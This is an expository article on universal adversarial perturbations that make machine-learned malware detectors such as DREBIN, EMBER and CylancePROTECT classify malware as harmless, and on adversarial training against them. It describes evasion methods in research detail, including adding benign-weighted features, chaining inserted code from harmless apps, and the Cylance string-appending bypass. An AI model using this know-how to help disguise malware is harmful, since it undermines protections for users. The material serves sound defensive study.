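# Adversarial Training Against Universal Perturbations in Malware Detection, and What It Costs Attackers

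## Learned malware detectors and how they are evaded

In malware detection, a universal perturbation is one fixed modification that causes a machine-learned detector to classify many different malicious programs as harmless. An attacker who finds one can reuse it repeatedly. The main countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the defender modifies malware in a similar way, still labels it as malware, and trains the detector on it. The retrained detector should be harder to fool, but it may miss more ordinary malware, raise more false alarms or take longer to train. The defence is therefore worthwhile only if it makes enough extra work for attackers to justify these drawbacks.

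A signature-based scanner compares each file with a database of known malware, so it misses a new malicious program until somebody has catalogued it. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, cite the security company Kaspersky's average of 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them Windows executables. Learned detectors can recognise new malware by generalising from labelled examples. Many are static, meaning that they examine a file without running it, and so can stop it before it has done anything. However, no static method can be right about every program, because the problem is undecidable in general, as Anderson and Roth (2018) acknowledge in *EMBER*.

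### From a program to a score

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. The detector extracts text strings from an app's manifest, the file in which the app declares its components and requests permissions, and from its disassembled code. The manifest yields four sets of strings: requested hardware, requested permissions, component names, and the system events to which the app responds. The code yields four more: calls to restricted functions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. Each app is represented by a vector with one position for every distinct string found in any app, about 545,000 in the original experiments. A position is 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if it does not.

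The classifier is a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. Training gives each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

DREBIN flags an app if its score $f(x)$, the sum of the weights of the app's features, exceeds a threshold $t$. In the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, one message-sending call had a weight of 1.12 and the permission to send messages had a weight of 0.84. Arp and colleagues valued the simplicity of this sum because a user can see which features caused an alarm. It is just as useful to an attacker, because features typical of harmless apps have negative weights, and adding one lowers the score of every app that lacks it by the same amount.

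EMBER is a dataset for detecting Windows malware that comes with a feature definition and a reference classifier. Anderson and Roth extracted its features from 1.1 million files in the portable executable (PE) format, the standard format for Windows programs. Like DREBIN, EMBER has eight groups of features, but they are more mixed. Five come from parsing the file's structure: general properties (such as file size), header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and sections. The other three do not depend on that structure. They are a histogram of byte values, a second histogram that pairs byte values with the local randomness of the data, and statistics about printable text. Many of the features are continuous, whereas DREBIN's are all zeros and ones. There are too many imported function names to give each its own position in the feature vector, so a hash function assigns each name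 to one of 1,024 bins. The resulting vector has 2,351 numbers. A second version added the data directories, a table of pointers in the header, and *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) gives the length of the new vector as 2,381.

EMBER's reference classifier consists of 100 gradient-boosted decision trees with 31 leaves each. Each tree sends a vector through threshold tests to a leaf that holds a number, and the sum of these numbers is the score. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier trees left. No feature has a fixed weight, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of others. An attacker therefore cannot simply read off a list of harmless-looking features, as they can with DREBIN.

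Researchers still use both systems, though they are old by the standards of machine learning. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found DREBIN's features still competitive on newer apps, though behind models built on function calls. EMBER has a successor dataset for Windows, *EMBER2024* (2025), but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still used a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data. One weakness of EMBER is that its labelled data excludes ambiguous files. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many engines, had flagged it, and harmless only if none had. They call the dataset relatively "easy".

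### Thresholds and error rates

The defender picks a threshold and flags any program that scores above it as malware. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware that scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless programs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the defender has to balance missed malware against false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC-ROC, summarizes the curve as one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen malware sample scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless program. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

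Detectors with nearly equal AUC-ROCs can miss quite different amounts of malware in use. Anderson and Roth compared their trees, which had an AUC-ROC of 0.99911, with MalConv, a neural network that works on raw bytes and had an AUC-ROC of 0.99821. At an FPR of 1%, the trees missed 1.8% of the malware and MalConv missed 2.7%, or 50% more.

Defenders care mostly about low FPRs, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a scanner checks a million files and 1,000 of them are malicious. With the threshold at 0.871, EMBER's classifier had an FPR of just under 0.1% and a TPR of about 93%. On these files, it would raise about 930 correct alarms and nearly 1,000 false ones. Allowing an FPR of 1% would catch about 50 more malicious files but add roughly 9,000 false alarms.

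The acceptable false positive rate (FPR) depends on the setting. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, say that malware detection often requires an FPR of 0.01% or lower. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) sets the limit at 0.001% for scanning a public repository of Python packages, and lower still where an alarm blocks a package. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable for DREBIN, reasoning that the average American smartphone held only 41 apps in 2012. But at that rate, if errors are independent, a user with 41 harmless apps has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

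At an FPR of 1%, DREBIN detected 94% of the malware in apps collected between 2010 and 2012. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of classifier on apps from 2017 and 2018. It detected 85.5% at the same FPR, with an AUC-ROC of 0.981. For EMBER, they report 92.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. These figures measure clean performance, on programs that nobody had modified to evade detection. The gap between the two DREBIN results shows how much the TPR depends on the dataset.

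### Feature space and problem space

An attacker can change the vector only by changing the program from which the detector computes it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this by distinguishing the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ of real programs from the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ of numerical vectors. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each program $z$ to its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that the classifier labels $x + \delta$ harmless. A problem-space attack requires a transformation $T$, or a chain of transformations, that changes the program itself so that the classifier labels it harmless and it still works.

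The distinction matters because $\varphi$ is not invertible for software, so an attacker cannot simply compute the ideal vector and convert it back into a program. Many programs share a vector, since DREBIN records only whether a string occurs, and EMBER's hashing can put different function names into the same bin. Other vectors correspond to no program. For example, DREBIN defines "used permissions" as permissions that the app also requests, so no app can produce a vector that marks a permission as used but not requested. The mapping is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient of the score back to the bytes of the file, as one can with the pixels of an image.

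A transformation that changes a program's feature vector as intended will usually change it in other ways too. Adding a function call to an app, for example, requires valid parameters and the code the call depends on, which also affect the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so the modified program's vector is $x + \delta + \eta$. Side effects may raise or lower the detector's score, and they can differ between two programs even when an attacker adds exactly the same thing to both. A universal perturbation in feature space is a single vector $\delta$ applied to every sample, but in problem space the attacker reuses a chain of transformations, and the change it makes to the vector varies with the program.

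Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on a program can exist only if a feature-space attack on its vector exists under the matching constraints. The reverse holds only if the attacker can set any feature to any value. A detector with no weakness in feature space therefore has none in problem space, but a feature-space weakness may be unreachable by any working program, and training the detector to close it may be wasted.

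Four constraints decide what is within reach:

- Available transformations are the attacker's toolkit, the changes that the attacker can make automatically. Often these are additions only, since removing parts of a program risks breaking it.
- Preserved behaviour requires the modified program to do what the original did. Whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable in general, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a suite of tests.
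- Robustness to preprocessing means that the modification survives any cleaning of the file before classification. A defender who strips out unused permissions, for instance, defeats an attack that depends on them without any machine learning.
- Plausibility means that the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.

Attackers can meet these demanding constraints. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from harmless apps into malware that DREBIN had detected. DREBIN then classified all of the modified malware as harmless, not counting apps on which the program-analysis tool failed. The same happened with Sec-SVM, a hardened variant of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average. The simulated attacker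 knew everything about the detector.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker reuses

That last condition makes it a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of these except the general kind of features the detector extracts. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows the features and trains a substitute detector on other data. The usual argument for testing a defence against white-box attacks is that its security should not depend on secrecy, but such a test is not necessarily the hardest. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) identifies the assumption that perfect knowledge represents the worst case as a common flaw in evaluations of malware detectors.

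Attacks also differ in how much of the work an attacker can reuse. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack is input-specific, because it selects new code for each malware sample. A universal attack finds one perturbation and applies it to all samples, and perturbations of this kind exist for both DREBIN and EMBER's classifier. Labaca-Castro and colleagues measure their success by the universal evasion rate (UER). For a set $M$ of malware samples and a perturbation $\delta$,

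$$\mathrm{UER}(\delta) = \frac{|\{x \in M : g(x+\delta) \neq y\}|}{|M|}$$

where $g(x+\delta)$ is the label that the classifier gives to the modified sample, $y$ is the correct label (here always "malware"), and the vertical bars count the members of a set. For a transformation chain $\mathbf{T}$ applied to a real program $z$, $\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))$ takes the place of $x + \delta$.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues include in $M$ only malware that the detector catches in its unmodified form, since a sample that already gets through needs no disguise. A UER of 20% therefore means that the detector still finds 80% of the malware it caught before the attack, not 80% of all malware. If it found 85.5% of all malware before the attack, it now finds 80% of that, or about 68%, assuming that the perturbation does not expose any of the samples the detector had missed.

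### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until its average error on the training data is small. Adversarial training does the same with the error measured on the worst permitted modification of each sample. In a form close to the one that Bostani and colleagues use for malware classifiers, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \,\le\, \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

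In the formula, $x$ is the feature vector of a training sample, $y$ is its correct label, and $x'$ is a modified version of $x$. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's output for $x'$ departs from $y$. It depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the classifier, such as DREBIN's weights. The size of the modification is $\|x'-x\|_p$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. When $p = 0$, the size is the number of changed features, and the limit is an L0 bound. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted modification that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples drawn from the data distribution $D$. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses $\theta$ to make the average of these largest losses as small as possible.

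In practice the two steps alternate. The training program runs an attack on a batch of samples, updates the classifier's parameters so that it labels the modified samples correctly, then attacks the updated classifier. Bostani and colleagues distinguish this from a simpler procedure, adversarial retraining, in which the defender generates evasive samples with some attack, adds them to the training set and trains on the enlarged set.

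The formulation came to malware from image recognition, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it the central object of study. It fits software less well. A small $\epsilon$ keeps an altered picture looking the same to a person, but an attacker can add a great deal to a program without changing what it does, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on feature changes is less relevant for real malware. The inner search usually follows the gradient of the loss, which a linear model or a neural network provides but EMBER's trees do not. The search also takes a lot of computation, and Labaca-Castro and colleagues consider the standard multi-step versions impractical for large datasets. It produces a separate $x'$ for each sample, as an input-specific attack does, whereas training against universal perturbations uses a modification that many samples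 share.

### A malware service as the adversary

An attacker would prefer a universal perturbation to a tailored one for financial reasons. Labaca-Castro and colleagues assume a profit-seeking adversary, such as a "malware as a service" provider that disguises other people's malware for a fee. The provider wants to make as much malware as possible undetectable, which brings in revenue, and to spend as little as possible on each sample. A universal perturbation serves both aims because the provider pays for the search once and spreads the cost over every sample that evades detection. The provider probably has only the finished files of its customers' programs, not the source code, which limits the transformations it can use and raises the risk that one breaks the program.

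The adversary is a modelling assumption that Labaca-Castro and colleagues base on attackers' general tendency to choose low effort and high reward. They do not describe the accounts of any actual service. The assumption suits a business that handles malware in bulk much better than an intelligence agency with a single target, since an attacker who needs one program to pass one detector can spend the few minutes that a tailored attack takes. A defence that removes universal perturbations but leaves tailored attacks intact could therefore hurt the business and hardly affect the agency.

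## How one modification can hide many malware samples

A universal perturbation works only if the detector has the same weakness across different malware samples, as linear detectors nearly always do.

### A toy detector

Suppose a linear detector flags every program that scores above 0, and three malware samples score 1, 2 and 4. An attacker adds the same two features to each sample. Both features are typical of harmless apps, and their weights are -1.5 and -1.0. If the samples had neither feature before, every score falls by 2.5, to -1.5, -0.5 and 1.5. Two of the three samples now pass as harmless, so the universal evasion rate (UER) is 67%.

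For any linear detector, the score after such an attack is

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \sum_{s \in \delta,\; s \notin x} w_s$$

where $\delta$ is the set of added features and the sum covers only those that the sample $x$ lacks. If the malware lacks all of them, the UER is the share of detected samples whose scores exceeded the threshold by no more than the sum takes away. To hide the third sample as well, the attacker adds more features of the same kind: two with weights of -0.8 each would bring its score from 1.5 to -0.1.

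An input-specific attack would add to each sample the most negatively weighted features it lacks, which for these three are the same ones. It has an advantage only when a sample already contains some of them, because adding them again changes nothing and the input-specific attack can add others instead. In practice that advantage is small, because features with strongly negative weights are rare in malware and almost every sample lacks them.

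A neural network doesn't give each feature a fixed weight, so adding the same feature can lower one sample's score a lot and another's hardly at all. Near any given sample, though, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the features, with the gradient at that sample as the weights. One perturbation can therefore work on many samples if their gradients are similar. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported such a case in image recognition, where a single faint pattern made neural networks misclassify most natural images.

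The smallest change that moves an input across a detector's decision boundary, the surface between the two classes, is perpendicular to the boundary at the point nearest the input. A linear detector's boundary is flat, so this direction is the same for every sample. A neural network's boundary curves, so the direction could differ between inputs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) attributes universal perturbations to correlations between different parts of the boundary, which a low-dimensional subspace captures. An attacker can therefore search a small set of directions for one that works on most inputs.

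*Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Barak and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence that malware detectors have the same weakness. Its attack evaded a neural network that works on raw bytes by injecting a short byte sequence into malicious files. The sequence also worked in other files and other malware families.

### Attacks on feature vectors

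Labaca-Castro and colleagues measured how close universal attacks come to input-specific ones. They used DREBIN20, the collection of Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and SLEIPNIR, a set of 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless Windows files. SLEIPNIR's features are zeros and ones, like DREBIN's, and record which of 22,761 Windows system functions a file calls. On each dataset, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network with two hidden layers. The attacks were white-box and could only add features.

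The universal attack on the linear classifier added the features with the most negative weights. The universal attack on the network computed the gradient at every malware sample in the test set, averaged these gradients and added the features that ranked highest by that average. The input-specific attack recomputed the gradient for each sample as it modified that sample. With 20 features changed, each attack caused both kinds of classifier to misclassify more than 95% of the malware on both datasets. Twenty features are 0.4% of the 5,000 that the DREBIN20 classifiers used, and 0.09% of SLEIPNIR's.

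The two attacks gave almost identical results against the linear classifiers, as expected from the toy detector. The networks were more robust to small perturbations, and on DREBIN20 the universal attack against the network was slightly weaker than the input-specific one.

Two choices in the experiment slightly favour the attacker. The error rate, unlike the UER, includes malware that the classifier missed even before modification. Labaca-Castro and colleagues also averaged the networks' gradients over the same malware on which they measured success, so this result does not show that the perturbation would work on other samples, though their experiments with real programs do test this.

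Some detectors take more changes to evade than others. Labaca-Castro and colleagues cite earlier feature-space work by Hou and colleagues, who needed nine changes to evade DREBIN completely but 65 and 100 changes to approach full evasion of two other Android detectors.

### Perturbations that carry over to other detectors

An attacker who cannot obtain a detector's parameters can compute a perturbation against a substitute detector. The attack then depends on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made for one detector to work on another.

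On DREBIN20, perturbations that Labaca-Castro and colleagues computed against the neural network transferred very well to the linear classifier and, when they changed few features, evaded it more often than they evaded the network. Perturbations computed against the linear classifier transferred less easily, and had to change about 80 features to evade the network more than 80% of the time. On SLEIPNIR the difference was smaller, and changing about 30 features was enough for a high evasion rate. Among neural networks of three different shapes, perturbations that changed 40 features almost always evaded detection, whichever network they were computed against.

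All of these classifiers had the same training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) gave the attacker only a tenth of the defender's training set to build a substitute model. Universal perturbations computed on substitutes still evaded an undefended neural network about 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and how much the attacker could change. On Android data, changing 50 features gave a success rate of about 72%, and changing 200 gave 95% to 98%. Perturbations tailored to each sample did about as well. The datasets and models differ from those of Labaca-Castro and colleagues, but the comparison suggests that an attacker with less knowledge can often compensate by changing more features.

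Larger changes can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Yang and colleagues added a drift detector, a second model that picks out programs unlike the training data for a human analyst to inspect. In their simulation, the analyst examined the 500 most unusual programs, and an attack succeeded only if the malware was classified as harmless and was not among those 500. With one drift detector, CADE, making large perturbations even larger could lower the success rate, because the modified vectors no longer resembled ordinary harmless programs. Large perturbations worked better against another, Transcendent, because it measures distance from the boundary between the classes, and larger perturbations move malware farther from that boundary on the harmless side.

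The evidence is less consistent when the two detectors use different kinds of features. *MAB-Malware* (2020) generated evasive files separately for EMBER's decision trees and for MalConv, the network that works on raw bytes, and describes the transfer between them as quite high. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), however, tested a random forest trained on EMBER data, MalConv, and ssdeep, a program that computes similarity hashes, and found that evasive files made for one did not generally evade the others. Ssdeep is especially hard to evade by only appending content, because most of the file still resembles the known malware.

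Both studies looked at evasive files in general, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbations that an attacker reuses. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) examined reuse against defences that vary the model an attacker faces. Most of the defences resisted the reused perturbations, and the average evasion rate was much lower than for the ordinary transfer attack. But these perturbations were sets of changes that happened to recur exactly among the files from the transfer attack. A perturbation optimised for reuse might do better.

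### Working Android apps

The strongest feature-space results assume that an attacker can add any feature without changing others. To find out what an attacker can do when the program must still work, Labaca-Castro and colleagues turned the input-specific attack of Pierazzi and colleagues into a universal one. They extracted 1,395 pieces of code from harmless apps, treated the insertion of each piece as one transformation, and selected whichever let the largest share of malware samples evade detection at once.

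A greedy search tried every available transformation on an exploration set of malware, kept the one with the highest UER, then looked for the best one to add to it, and so on up to ten. The researchers drew the exploration set from apps they had held out when training the detector. They measured the result on a separate test set of 4,503 malicious apps, all of which the undefended DREBIN classifier had detected before modification.

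A single transformation let 4,413 of the 4,503 apps evade detection, a UER of 98%, and a chain of two reached 100%. The search had used other apps, so the perturbation must exploit something general about the detector. Detectors miss more malware as it evolves, which would have inflated the attack's apparent success, so the researchers split the data at random, ignoring the apps' dates. The experiment therefore does not show how long a perturbation stays useful as malware and detectors change.

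Most transformations were much weaker than the best one. Of the 1,395, 46% had a UER below 10%, 29% reached at least 50%, and about 5% (roughly 70) reached at least 90%. Transformations in this last group changed 18.5 features on average, including side effects, which is close to the 20 allowed in the feature-space experiment. A typical app in the dataset has only about 50 features, so one insertion can change more than a third as many features as a typical app has. This helps explain why such a short chain is enough.

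The attack also worked without the search. Labaca-Castro and colleagues built 1,000 chains by choosing transformations at random, and chains of five had a median UER above 90%. They call this a black-box attack because it does not use the detector's scores. However, they had chosen the 1,395 pieces of code in the pool because they contained features important to recognising harmless apps, so an attacker would first have to assemble a similar pool.

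Replacing the linear classifier with a neural network gave little protection. The best single transformation had a UER of 78.8% against the undefended network, which rose to 97.3% with four transformations and 99.5% with ten. Random chains appeared to work even better on the network than on the linear model. The network is more useful once the defender trains it against the attack.

### Windows executables

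The Windows attack was much less successful. It targeted EMBER's classifier with a toolkit of ten transformations that work directly on the bytes of a finished file by adding content, altering existing fields or compressing the file. EMBER supplies extracted features but no executables, so Labaca-Castro and colleagues collected 1,100 malicious files from public repositories, all of which the classifier detected. They used 100 for the search and 1,000 for the test, then excluded eight that caused parsing errors.

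On Android, the search could count how many apps evaded detection. On Windows, the researchers expected that one transformation would rarely be enough to evade detection, so counting would not show which one worked best. They therefore let the attacker see the classifier's confidence scores and choose the transformation that lowered the average score most. Some commercial products reveal such scores. If a product does not, an attacker could use a substitute detector or, because there are only ten transformations, try every short combination.

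The best chain had four transformations and made 298 of the 992 files (30%) evade detection. Longer chains did no better. One of the four transformations made 270 files evade detection by itself.

The paper's summary table does not quite match these counts. At a threshold of 0.90, it gives a UER of 34.1% for four transformations and 4.0% for one. At a threshold of 0.87, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%, the UER for four transformations fell to 20.3%, probably because many disguised files had scored just below 0.90.

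Labaca-Castro and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between Android and Windows:

- The Windows toolkit is smaller and cruder. An Android app contains bytecode that established tools can edit precisely, while a Windows attacker without the source code has to alter bytes and cannot calculate in advance how a change will affect the feature vector.
- Windows files break more easily. One chain left 301 files unable to run, against an average of about 33 for the other chains they examined. It consisted of an effective pair of transformations plus one more, and the addition reduced the evasion rate by almost 40%.

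With the toy detector, every added feature brings more samples below the threshold. But on Windows, an extra transformation can break some of the programs it is meant to hide. This limits how many transformations a malware service can use, because it cannot sell a file that does not run.

The comparison also changes the classifier, from a linear model to decision trees, so the toolkit and breakage may not explain the whole gap. Windows detectors do not seem inherently much harder to fool. The feature-space attack on SLEIPNIR succeeded more than 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues evaded a neural network at least 77% of the time on Windows data while changing only the 17 of 2,381 features they considered safe to modify. Both attacks set feature values directly, so there was no program to break, and neither involved decision trees.

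The 30% figure comes from one search with one set of tools, so it is not an upper limit for universal attacks on Windows, and better tools could raise it. Genetic programming, an alternative search method, reached only 3.5% with chains of ten transformations because it tended to repeat transformations and corrupt the files. Labaca-Castro and colleagues report that input-specific attacks, which start afresh for every file, typically achieved about 24% against Windows detectors, and a more recent one achieved 40%. Their single reusable chain was therefore already competitive with input-specific attacks.

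### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, demonstrated a universal perturbation against a commercial product, BlackBerry's CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to classify Windows files from about 7,000 features. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that many of those features depended on text strings in the file, and that strings found in one well-known harmless program pushed the score strongly towards "harmless". These strings had the same effect as the negative weights in the toy detector, and adding one fixed set of them to a malicious file often hid it.

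The product scored files from -1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Modifying Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, raised its score from -852 to 999. Skylight Cyber reported success with all ten programs on a list of the most common malware of May 2019, and then tested 384 malicious files from online repositories. In the strongest version of the attack, 340 of them (88.54%) passed as harmless. The researchers also ran some modified programs on machines protected by the product, and nothing blocked them.

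Other accounts give lower rates. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%" for the same number of files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even at 50%, CERT considered the attacker's effort low, since the method didn't require rewriting the malware. Adi Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week.

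The researchers published on 18 July without warning the company because they did not consider their finding a software vulnerability in the usual sense. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. In research on perturbations, "universal" has a broader meaning, and a single modification that hides half of all samples would qualify.

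The company added checks to detect tampered features before they could affect the score, adjusted the model to flag when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It fixed its cloud service first and sent an update to customers' computers over the following days.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. But it inferred from attacks on neural networks in other fields that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a block list would be quick to build and easy to defeat. Correcting the bias would mean relying much less on strings, retraining the model and validating it again.

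In September the company published the result of a test it had commissioned from SE Labs, an independent testing organisation. SE Labs modified common malware with the original technique and with others that attackers might plausibly try. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the updated product detected every variation, though the announcement does not give the number of samples. That same month, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the fix in the enterprise edition, which SE Labs had tested.

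## How detectors are trained against universal perturbations

Standard adversarial training prepares a detector for an attacker who tailors a modification to each sample. An attacker who reuses one modification across samples has less freedom, and the defender can change the training objective to reflect that.

### One perturbation for all samples

In the min-max problem for input-specific attacks, the maximum is inside the average, because the attacker modifies each sample separately. If all samples have to share one perturbation $\delta$, the maximum moves outside the average:

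$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \,\le\, \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker picks a single $\delta$ for all samples to maximize the average loss, and may have to give up fooling the detector on some samples to fool it on others. Suppose there are two samples and two permitted perturbations. The first perturbation causes a loss of 1 on the first sample and 0 on the second, and the second perturbation does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each sample gets an average loss of 1, while one who must use the same perturbation for both gets 0.5.

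Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, put this in general terms. They define the expected risk $\rho_{exp}$ as the average loss on unmodified inputs, the universal risk $\rho_{uni}$ as the average loss under the worst shared perturbation, and the adversarial risk $\rho_{adv}$ as the average loss when every input gets its own worst perturbation. For any classifier,

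$$\rho_{exp} \le \rho_{uni} \le \rho_{adv}$$

as long as the attacker may also leave inputs unchanged. The first inequality holds because "no change" is one of the shared perturbations available. The second holds because an attacker who can tailor perturbations can always choose the same one for every input.

A detector that does well against input-specific attacks must also do well against universal perturbations of the same size. But training against input-specific attacks prepares the detector for many attacks that a reused perturbation cannot carry out, and Mummadi and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy on clean inputs more than necessary. The distinction matters less for linear detectors than for neural networks, because input-specific and universal attacks on linear detectors add mostly the same features, and the two risks are nearly equal.

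The choice of loss also matters. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so a perturbation can achieve a high average loss by raising the loss on one sample enough. Suppose that, out of ten samples, one perturbation raises the loss to 30 on a single sample and another raises it to 2.3 on six. If the remaining losses are near zero, the averages are 3.0 and about 1.4, so an attacker maximizing the average loss would choose the perturbation that fools only one sample.

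Mummadi and colleagues cap each sample's loss at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, during the search for a perturbation. The averages in the example become 0.16 and 0.97, so the search selects the perturbation that fools six samples. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) cap the loss for the same reason in *Universal Adversarial Training*, and find that this makes their attack on an image classifier more successful.

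### Updating one perturbation throughout training

To solve the new problem exactly, a defender would have to build a universal perturbation from scratch after every update of the network. Each one requires many passes over the data, and earlier researchers had concluded that this made the approach infeasible. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single perturbation and refine it as training goes on. They work through the images in minibatches, small groups that the program processes together, and do the following for each:

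1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to every image in the minibatch, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.
2. Compute how the average loss changes with each pixel of $\delta$, and move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Cut back any pixel of $\delta$ that now exceeds the permitted size $\epsilon$, and carry $\delta$ over to the next minibatch.

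The second step, in symbols, is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\left[\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]\right)$$

where $B$ is the minibatch and $\nabla_{\delta} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Taking only the sign of the gradient turned out to be important. When Shafahi and colleagues moved $\delta$ in proportion to the gradient itself, the simulated attacker was weaker, and so was the resulting network. In the extreme case of an attacker that does nothing, adversarial training is just ordinary training.

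Training against a universal perturbation this way takes about twice as long as ordinary training, because each minibatch needs one gradient for the parameters and another for the perturbation. Input-specific training with seven attack steps per minibatch needs about four times as much computation.

The faster version avoids most of the extra computation. A single backward pass, which carries the loss back through the network's layers, can provide the gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation. The program then updates both at once, so the perturbation's update is based on the network as it was before its parameters changed. Shafahi and colleagues expected this to matter little, since a universal perturbation hardly depends on the particular images in a minibatch.

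They tested both versions by computing new universal perturbations against the trained networks. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of images the networks classified correctly.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
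| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Input-specific, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | not trained | not trained |
| Universal, alternating | 93.5% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, universal training beat input-specific training on both measures, as one would expect if input-specific training spends effort on attacks the model never faces. The version that needs less computation lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and about 14 on ImageNet, so the order of the updates does matter on a harder task. The ImageNet figures come from AlexNet, an old and fairly small network, which also lost 7 to 8 points of clean accuracy.

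Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated in small steps could keep up with the changing network. If it fell behind, the network would learn to resist an outdated attack but remain vulnerable to a new one. The alternating method held up well against new perturbations in these tests, so the doubt seems more justified for the lower-compute version, at least on ImageNet.

### Sharing perturbations within a minibatch

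In shared adversarial training, Mummadi and colleagues split each minibatch of $d$ images into "heaps" of $s$ images and compute a new perturbation for each heap. Each perturbation has to work only on the images in its heap. With 128 images and $s = 64$, for example, there are two perturbations, and each applies to 64 images.

The program starts with a random perturbation for each heap. It then averages the gradients of the loss over the images in the heap, moves the perturbation in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts it back to the permitted size. It repeats these steps a few times (four in the CIFAR-10 experiments), then adds each perturbation to all the images in its heap and updates the network using the correct labels.

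The number $s$, which Mummadi and colleagues call the sharedness, sets how close the training comes to the universal objective. With $s = 1$, every image has its own perturbation, and the method is standard adversarial training. If heaps double in size by merging in pairs, two groups that could each have had their own perturbation now have to share one, so the attacker's best result can only get worse:

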